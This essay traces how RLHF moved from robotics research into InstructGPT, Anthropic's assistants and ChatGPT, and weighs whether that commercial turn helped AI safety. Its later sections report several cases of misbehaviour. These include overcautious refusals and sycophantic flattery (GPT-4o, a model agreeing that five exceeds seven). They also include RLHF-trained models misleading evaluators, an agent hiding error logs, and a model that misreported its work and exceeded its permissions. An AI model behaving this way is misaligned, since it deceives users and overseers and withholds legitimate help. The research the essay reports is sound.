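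Their stated motive was safety. They wrote that current AI systems were hard to understand, predict and control, and that more powerful ones might cause "truly devastating results". Most alignment research had dealt with narrow systems, single techniques or theory. They thought researchers had a good excuse for this before large language models, because no general-purpose AI had existed to study. This argument is close to the third explanation for why text came late, and some of the people making it had worked on the robots and games. But they were explaining the delay in studying general assistants, not the order in which RLHF reached robots and text.

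Their definition also made usefulness part of alignment. Buyers would want an assistant to be helpful and honest, so a researcher who made a model more helpful was now both doing alignment work and improving a potential product.

The researchers also had to consider whether safer models would be worse at other things. The alignment tax is the performance a model loses when its developers make it safer or better aligned with what people want. *Code Red!* (2025), a study of language models in programming, also counts the extra development resources and the delay before release as part of this tax. Any of these could discourage a company with competitors from making its models safer or better aligned.

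Askell and colleagues measured the tax from a mild treatment that used no reinforcement learning. Before each test question, they gave the model about 4,600 words of invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two Python programming tests, these conversations made small models do worse but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters do noticeably better. Models of every size did slightly worse on a word-prediction test. The tax was therefore small for large models, though the researchers warned that stronger treatments might increase it.

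### InstructGPT

OpenAI sold access to its GPT-3 model through an API, which let a customer's software send text to the model and receive a continuation. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, not to do what a customer asked. Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if continuing a list on a web page.

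Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. This was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, and Leike and Paul Christiano both took part. The training had three stages:

| Stage | What the contractors did | Prompts | What the training produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Wrote good answers | About 13,000 | A version of GPT-3 that imitates those answers |
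| Reward model | Ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each prompt | About 33,000 | A model with 6 billion parameters that scores answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing further | About 31,000 | A policy that earns high scores from the reward model |

Most of the prompts came from customers trying an earlier InstructGPT model on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. A recurring notice told them that OpenAI might train on their data. To start the process, contractors had written prompts themselves, basing some on the uses people described when applying for access. The training data therefore reflected what customers wanted from the product.

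One ranking gives the program many comparisons: 6 pairs from four answers, or 36 from nine. The pairs are not independent, since someone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking without ties carries at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits, compared with up to 36 bits for 36 independent comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues treated every pair as a separate example, the reward model began to memorise the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

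The main test used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. When GPT-3 received examples of how to follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But on a test of truthful answers, the small model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size.

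Contractors who had produced training data agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and a separate group who had produced none agreed about 77 per cent of the time. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

During training, the team put helpfulness first. They left the question of when a model should refuse a request to later work, because it required difficult design decisions. In the final tests, they told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent against 41). It produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but much more when prompted to be toxic. The researchers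 saw this tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

### Reducing the tax

InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including two on reading comprehension, one on picking a plausible continuation of a text, and one on translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They worried that it would give people a reason to use unaligned models that were better at these tasks.

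Their remedy was to add a term to the quantity that Ziegler and colleagues had maximised:

average of R(x, y) + γ · average of ln π(t)

R(x, y) is the reward for an answer minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The new term uses passages *t* from the ordinary text GPT-3 originally trained on. It is higher when the policy still gives that text a high probability, and the number γ sets its weight.

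The team also tried raising the drift penalty, but this lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores. The penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, which is probably why it did little to protect other skills. Adding the new term reduced the drop in scores on every test without making people like the answers less. InstructGPT then did better than GPT-3 on the continuation test but still did worse on translation and reading.

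For the largest model, imitation and reinforcement learning took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a measure of computing work), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, which is a business argument for alignment as well as a safety argument.

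On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. Customers had been using test versions for more than a year. The default models learned from the same human data as those in the paper, but by a slightly different method, so the paper's figures do not describe them exactly. The announcement also repeats the point about the tax, that fewer people will adopt aligned models if alignment makes them worse at tasks people care about.

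### Helpfulness against harmlessness

InstructGPT's training mostly left harmlessness for later. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a model to be both helpful and harmless. Workers chatted with a model that gave two answers at each turn, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. For helpfulness, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the researchers then treated as the worse one. The workers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

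The alignment tax depended on the size of the model. Small models lost a lot of ability on standard language tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on almost all of these tests when they saw no examples, and did about as well as before when they saw some. Training on conversations also made the larger models better at programming, although a plain model did slightly better if its prompt contained a couple of sample programs. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a large model without alignment training, and they expected aligned models to be more "user-friendly and deployable".

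Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at picking the better answer by the other standard. One would expect this when a user asks how to rob a bank, because the most helpful answer is also the most harmful.

Some early policies recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought this happened because refusing is easy to learn and scores very well on harmlessness, while being helpful takes much more skill. Their data made the problem worse. Workers had always continued each conversation from the more harmful answer, so the model rarely saw a good way to handle a harmful request. The researchers wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why the request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it.

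Using more helpfulness prompts in training solved part of the problem. Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data could judge both, and larger models did this better. But when people judged helpfulness alone, they still preferred a model trained only for helpfulness. So even when alignment is defined to include usefulness, some of what makes an assistant safe also makes it less appealing to users.

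Anthropic soon relied less on people for safety training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), its researchers used human comparisons to train a purely helpful assistant, then used mostly an AI system's judgements to make it harmless.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained ChatGPT by the same methods as InstructGPT, with small differences in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could draw on a model's suggestions. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogues. Trainers then chatted with the model, and OpenAI picked some of the model's messages at random, generated alternatives and had the trainers rank them. It repeated the reward modelling and reinforcement learning several times, starting from a newer model in the GPT-3.5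 series.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was releasing ChatGPT to get feedback from users and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. ChatGPT was free during this "research preview". OpenAI particularly wanted reports of harmful answers in ordinary use, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. It credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", so it presented the method mainly as a safety measure.

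OpenAI also listed faults caused by the training. ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more complete, a bias that Stiennon and colleagues had seen in summaries. Reinforcement learning had no "source of truth", because the reward model could only predict what trainers would prefer. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

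### Why preference training suits a product

A person judging a chatbot's answer does nearly what a user does, which is to read it and decide whether it is any good, whereas a person judging a clip of a robot sees a small part of the task. The training signal for a chatbot is therefore close to the quality that the company is selling.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried training GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, people preferred InstructGPT to the two resulting models 78 and 79 per cent of the time. The public collections consisted mostly of tasks that a program can score, such as classifying texts or answering factual questions, but these made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests. About 57 per cent were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, which have no good automatic score. The old reason for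 using preferences, that the goal is hard to write down, therefore applied to most of what customers wanted.

Raters still differ from users. OpenAI's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they did not know why a customer had written a prompt. The customer may not be the end user either. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. Raters can also be wrong or easy to please, and preference training can teach a model to flatter. Bai and colleagues noticed that their raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The raters also slightly preferred the assistant's answers to those of professional writers, although the researchers thought many of the writers' questions were too easy. When a researcher asked the assistant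 whether five is greater than seven, it answered yes and defended the answer.

Tone and format matter a great deal in a product, and they are easier to compare than to define. Lambert gives the example of two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the person to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. The advice is much the same, but many people would prefer the second reply.

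Experiments by Askell and colleagues suggest that comparisons are most useful for qualities such as tone, which come in degrees. The researchers trained some models to tell better examples from worse ones and others to imitate good examples. Learning from comparisons worked much better than imitation when the examples ranged from worse to better, as summaries do, but made little difference when they were simply right or wrong, like programs that pass or fail their tests.

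The raters' tastes, or the instructions they receive, then shape how the product answers. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When the researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspected the instruction had caused this hedging.

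Products also bring in more data as people use them. The French group's robots needed someone to watch every run and put the robot back at the start, while a chat user writes a new prompt and reads the answer without being asked to. In the InstructGPT work, customers supplied only the prompts and contractors did the ranking. Anthropic's hired workers supplied both prompts and rankings, and for about five weeks Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly every week and gave the workers the new versions to talk to. To check that the newer data was better and not just more plentiful, they trained two policies on the same number of comparisons. Workers clearly preferred the one whose data came partly from improved models. With ChatGPT, OpenAI asked the public to send feedback through the same interface they used to chat.

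### One stage among several

Lambert, who has a doctorate in robotics and built an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT appeared, writes that many developers doubted in 2023 that they needed RLHF. A few thousand example answers could make a small open model behave somewhat like ChatGPT, and a common saying was that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment". Cost was part of the reason, since few open groups could afford $100,000 to $1 million for preference data. Direct preference optimisation then made the training simpler. Since late 2023, according to Lambert, developers have needed some form of preference training to release a good model.

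By 2026, preference training was one of three main methods for turning a pretrained model into a product. The others were training on example answers, which teaches the model the format of questions and answers, and training with checkable rewards. Lambert illustrates the combined effect of all three with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A pretrained model names George W. Bush, then drifts into other facts and fragments of web pages from the period. After the later stages of training, a model names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops.

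Training on example answers teaches a model to predict each next token of a good answer. Preference training is based on judgments of whole answers, including ones to avoid, so it can affect qualities that no single word carries, such as patience or warmth. Lambert warns against dismissing these qualities as mere style, because the way an assistant presents information affects how well people take it in.

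Developers can use the same training to give a model a character, a recognisable manner that it keeps across conversations. Lambert's book has a chapter on character and products, and according to its summary, the major laboratories use RLHF "to subtly match their models to their products". In 2011 the judge decided whether a robot had come closer to its target, but by 2026 the judge might be deciding how a company's assistant should sound.

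### Stated motives and inferred ones

In each of their papers and announcements from 2019 to 2022, the laboratories gave safety as a reason for the work. OpenAI and Anthropic also said they wanted models that people would find useful. Product concerns shaped what OpenAI measured, since contractors had to mark whether each InstructGPT answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

Bai and colleagues warned that AI as a whole could become less safe if companies used alignment data to keep competitors out, and they urged laboratories to share it.

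None of these documents shows that expected revenue was the reason for choosing the method, or that RLHF made ChatGPT popular. The second claim is common. Lambert, for example, writes that RLHF "enabled the massive success" of the release and that the companies which adopted it early ended up winning. This may well be right, and the InstructGPT tests support it, since people strongly preferred the trained models to GPT-3. But ChatGPT was also free, had a simple chat window and used a newer underlying model, and OpenAI's announcement does not compare it with a version trained without RLHF. Companies that adopted RLHF early may also have had better pretrained models and more money.

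Ouyang and colleagues wrote in a footnote that companies commonly train models on human data, but usually to do well at the company's own task, whereas they aimed to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. They also valued having real customers because this gave them feedback on which alignment techniques worked. But these were OpenAI's customers, so a model that followed their instructions better was both a successful alignment experiment and a better product. The experiment would have looked much the same whether the company cared more about alignment or the product.

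## Whether the commercial turn helped or hurt safety

InstructGPT and ChatGPT turned a technique from safety research into a commercial success, and people who worry about advanced AI still disagree about whether that made the world safer. Much of the argument has taken place on two linked online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The best-known defence of the work, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), appeared there about two months after ChatGPT's release.

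### Christiano's defence

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to produce the actions they rate highly. He never expected this to be enough, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do serious harm, when correcting it would be too late. But more ambitious proposals, such as recursive reward modelling and debate, also learn from expensive human judgements. In debate, for example, AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Researchers therefore had to get the simple version working first.

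According to Christiano, most machine-learning researchers before 2017 thought even learning from human preferences was impractical, so they weren't interested in the harder problems that would follow. A working system would change their minds and give safety researchers real failures to study instead of predicted ones.

Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise AI systems, defended the same order of work in a discussion of *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research by someone who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI. Marks argued that if researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debate helped or the model had only benefited from human judgements.

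Christiano's post also gives a first-hand account of why text came after robots. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, one of the main developers of OpenAI's first GPT model, helped Christiano build a prototype that used LSTMs, an older type of language model. It did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano considered language the most important area for this research and had hoped to finish a version in the first half of 2018. Geoffrey Irving's larger team finished one in 2019, after building much of the necessary infrastructure while colleagues were developing GPT-2. The account means that the 2017 team had not overlooked text, and it is the most direct support for the third explanation from anyone involved. However, Christiano was writing more than five years later and does not say what was wrong with the prototype.

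The last part of the defence is that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway. In early 2023 Christiano thought that RLHF worked only slightly better than imitating good examples and mattered little to revenue. As it came to matter more, other people would have had more reason to develop it. Christiano guessed that the work on RLHF and the early language-model training at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

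On this argument, holding back could even have been harmful, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then invested heavily all at once when they realized their mistake. Christiano would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a cheaper system leaves more room for a sudden jump in spending.

### What the critics answer

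Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent on that definition. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Both estimates are guesses, but they are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Habryka was at least as worried that more large companies would now compete, which would make regulation harder.

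Habryka also pointed out that safety researchers had defended their work on RLHF as something that might not have happened without them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was inevitable. Christiano answered that doing it early let researchers start sooner on the next method. The benefit then depends on what they did with the extra time, and Christiano conceded that the follow-up methods had not worked well on models the size of GPT-3. Christiano had expected debate and similar ideas to become interesting with a mid-sized model, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

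*What just happened?* gives another argument against the claim of inevitability. Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic's founders had also come from OpenAI. So the competitors who would supposedly have done the work anyway were often safety researchers too, and could make the same argument about OpenAI. This weakens the claim that others would have built chatbots just as soon. It weakens the claim that they would have done so eventually by less, because a method that improves a product tends to attract people with no interest in safety.

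The same essay objects that people can use the argument about sudden jumps to justify speeding up almost anything, as long as they assume that something else will slow progress later. One reader replied that the argument concerns how fast progress is at a given level of ability, not when models reach that level. If models reach it earlier, when fewer chips exist, the next steps take longer and researchers have more time to study systems that are almost dangerous. Another reader, who had once found this convincing, doubted that four more years of better chips would have made later progress much faster.

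Critics also say that RLHF makes models look safer than they are. A company can train away the bad behaviour that people notice without fixing its cause, which removes the warning signs. Christiano accepts that some behaviour looks fine and is not, but replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They could also train a model with poorly informed judges and have better-informed judges check the results, which would produce the failure they want to study. This reply works for researchers inside the laboratories but is weaker for the public and governments, who mostly see the finished product.

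### Would instruction training have been enough?

Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. If he was right, RLHF did little to speed up commercial AI, and most of Habryka's argument fails.

OpenAI had sold two models that allowed a rough comparison of training methods. According to commenters on Christiano's post, they shared a base model. The earlier one, text-davinci-002, learned to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, while the later one, text-davinci-003, learned from a reward model. Christiano considered the difference real but modest. A reader who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year thought the big improvement came between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another, who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found it unimpressive and thought ChatGPT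 was much better at conversation.

But text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows what a reward model and reinforcement learning added, not how a chatbot would have done without any human judgements of its answers.

In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users. Habryka saw this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, and predicted that Microsoft would need the method to fix it. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was a guess by the writer Gwern. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained the model badly, since Sydney repeated itself far more than other models without RLHF. A third suggestion, which may explain why people disagreed so much, was that imitation and RLHF may produce similarly good answers most of the time, while RLHF is much better at preventing terrible ones,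 which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, sided with the critics on this point. *What just happened?* quotes him saying of Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." The essay also cites the finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT to a model more than a hundred times larger. The larger model was plain GPT-3, not a model that had learned from examples, as the essay describes it, so the result does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of learning from examples. In other InstructGPT tests, people preferred models that imitated good answers to GPT-3, and preferred models that had also gone through reinforcement learning to models that had only learned by imitation. Both stages therefore seem to have helped.

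A company could settle the technical part by training two versions of one base model, one on example conversations and the other on comparisons, with the same number of paid hours spent on each kind of data. It would then give both to similar groups of users, including some who try to provoke bad answers. If the version trained on examples kept as many users as the other and caused few more scandals, Christiano would be right. The experiment could not show how the public would have received that version in November 2022, when the free chat window was new to most people.

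### Did the method give safety researchers influence?

One argument for working inside AI companies is that people who build something useful have a say in how the company uses it. Some evidence for this comes from DeepMind. A former member of its communications and policy staff, commenting on *What just happened?*, recalled that researchers had guidance to dismiss the risk of human extinction as science fiction if asked about it, and to talk about uses such as health. Changing that guidance took months of internal lobbying. It became easier as public opinion shifted and as safety researchers such as Irving joined. Irving's reputation came largely from the language work at OpenAI.

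The essayist thinks the influence also ran the other way. While at OpenAI, the essayist accepted chief executive Sam Altman's argument that faster progress now would prevent a more dangerous jump later, and began to doubt his sincerity only after hearing of plans to raise enormous sums for chip factories. The essayist found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there.

Marks reported that Anthropic's leaders had generally responded well to good arguments from safety staff, but admitted that leaders who could mislead Marks could mislead others too. Marks still called political leverage a weak reason to join a company, and expected employees to lose influence quickly as AI systems took over more of the research. *Have we already lost?* (2026) adds that safety staff have continued to leave OpenAI and that Anthropic has substantially loosened its published safety policy.

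In September 2026, OpenAI's release plans came into open conflict with its safety standards. The company had intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but shelved it after testing. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off "for anything regarding safety and alignment".

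According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026), Astra had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles exist because the user has not given permission. This trade-off resembles the one between helpfulness and harmlessness that Bai and colleagues encountered in 2022. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the problem and has disclosed nothing that links it to preference training.

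Supporters of working inside companies can cite OpenAI's decision to give up a planned release because of alignment tests, while critics can reply that a model close to release had become worse at telling users the truth about its own actions. The episode doesn't show how much influence the safety staff had, because customers wouldn't want an agent that misreports its work either, so a purely commercial company might also have held it back. Stronger evidence would be a case where safety staff stopped the release of a model that would have sold well and pleased its users. A record of every such dispute, including those the safety staff lost, would be far more informative than the cases companies choose to announce.

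### Do judges reward pleasing answers over true ones?

Christiano and the critics agree that RLHF has serious limits. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, quote Christiano's description of it as a "basic solution" that should make harder work possible. They divide its problems among the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. Researchers can reduce some of these problems by improving RLHF. Casper and colleagues consider others fundamental, such as people's inability to reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, and think these need a different approach.

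Suppose judges compare a correct but plain answer with a wrong one that is confident and agrees with the user. If they notice the mistake one time in three and otherwise choose the confident answer, the wrong answer wins two comparisons out of three. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the reward model will then score it higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, and the policy will learn to write such answers more often. Hiring more judges only makes that estimate more precise. Assuming that people sometimes answer at random, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, does not help either, because these mistakes favour the wrong answer instead of being spread evenly between the two.

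Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this kind of flattery in five commercial assistants, which would, for example, abandon a correct answer when the user questioned it. In a set of human comparisons, agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. But the model the researchers followed through training was already flattering users before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF cannot be the only cause.

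In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people only a few minutes to check models' answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people approved of their answers more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. This is the best evidence that RLHF can make a model look better than it is.

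The judge may also see only part of what happened. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons describes an attempt to work out mathematically how RLHF could lead to deception in systems like those already in use. Suppose an agent installs software and the judge reads only the log. The agent earns the same approval for hiding the error messages as for a successful installation, and hiding them may be easier. The simulated robot did something similar in 2017 when it put its hand between the camera and the object.

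In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but none of the tests used to decide on launches measured flattery. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update.

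The episode shows what can happen when the training signal is close to a measure of customer satisfaction. Users liked the individual answers, and a company that looked only at their ratings would have kept the update. But OpenAI's account implies that its main reward signal had been limiting flattery, so the effect depends on how a company collects and combines people's judgements.

Researchers could help separate these causes by training one model on quick comparisons and another on comparisons by experts with time, tools and a full record of what the model did, then testing both on questions with known answers. If the flattery disappeared in the second model, better feedback could fix it. If it persisted, or came back on questions the experts could not check, Casper and colleagues would be right to call the problem fundamental.

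Some researchers think that alignment has already passed this stage. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models have passed the level at which reliable human supervision can make them safe, but that researchers can still improve their alignment, so progress did not stall at the point where RLHF "runs out of steam". That would support Christiano's idea of RLHF as a first step. The same post warns against expecting one clever idea to solve alignment, and calls for many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and following the user's intentions.

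### Whose preferences count?

Even careful judges may disagree because they want different things. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) questioned whether people's preferences can be measured and combined into one reward. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers on learning from human feedback and found it unclear how to collect unbiased feedback on subjective values.

Ordinary RLHF tends to turn a majority view into nearly the only view the model expresses. If the starting model gives two answers to a political question equally often, and 60 per cent of judges prefer the first, the reward model scores the first higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(4.1), or about 58, so the trained model gives it 98 per cent of the time.

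Sometimes no set of scores can represent the judges' combined preferences. If one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry rule then gives all three answers the same score, as it would if nobody had any preference.

The company decides much of this when it writes the instructions for its judges. *What just happened?* complains that "harmless" came to mean "politically acceptable" and counts three of the six kinds of harm listed in one Anthropic study as ideological, including extremist texts and social biases. Other people would call extremist texts an ordinary safety problem. No set of comparisons can settle that disagreement, because the judges must first know which definition to apply.

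Researchers can at least measure how much the choice of judges matters. They could have groups of people from different countries and with different politics compare the same answers, train a reward model on each group's choices, and count how often the models rank the answers differently. The differences may be small for tasks such as summarising a report. Where they are large, someone has to choose whose judgements to use or let users choose, and today the company selling the assistant mostly makes that decision.
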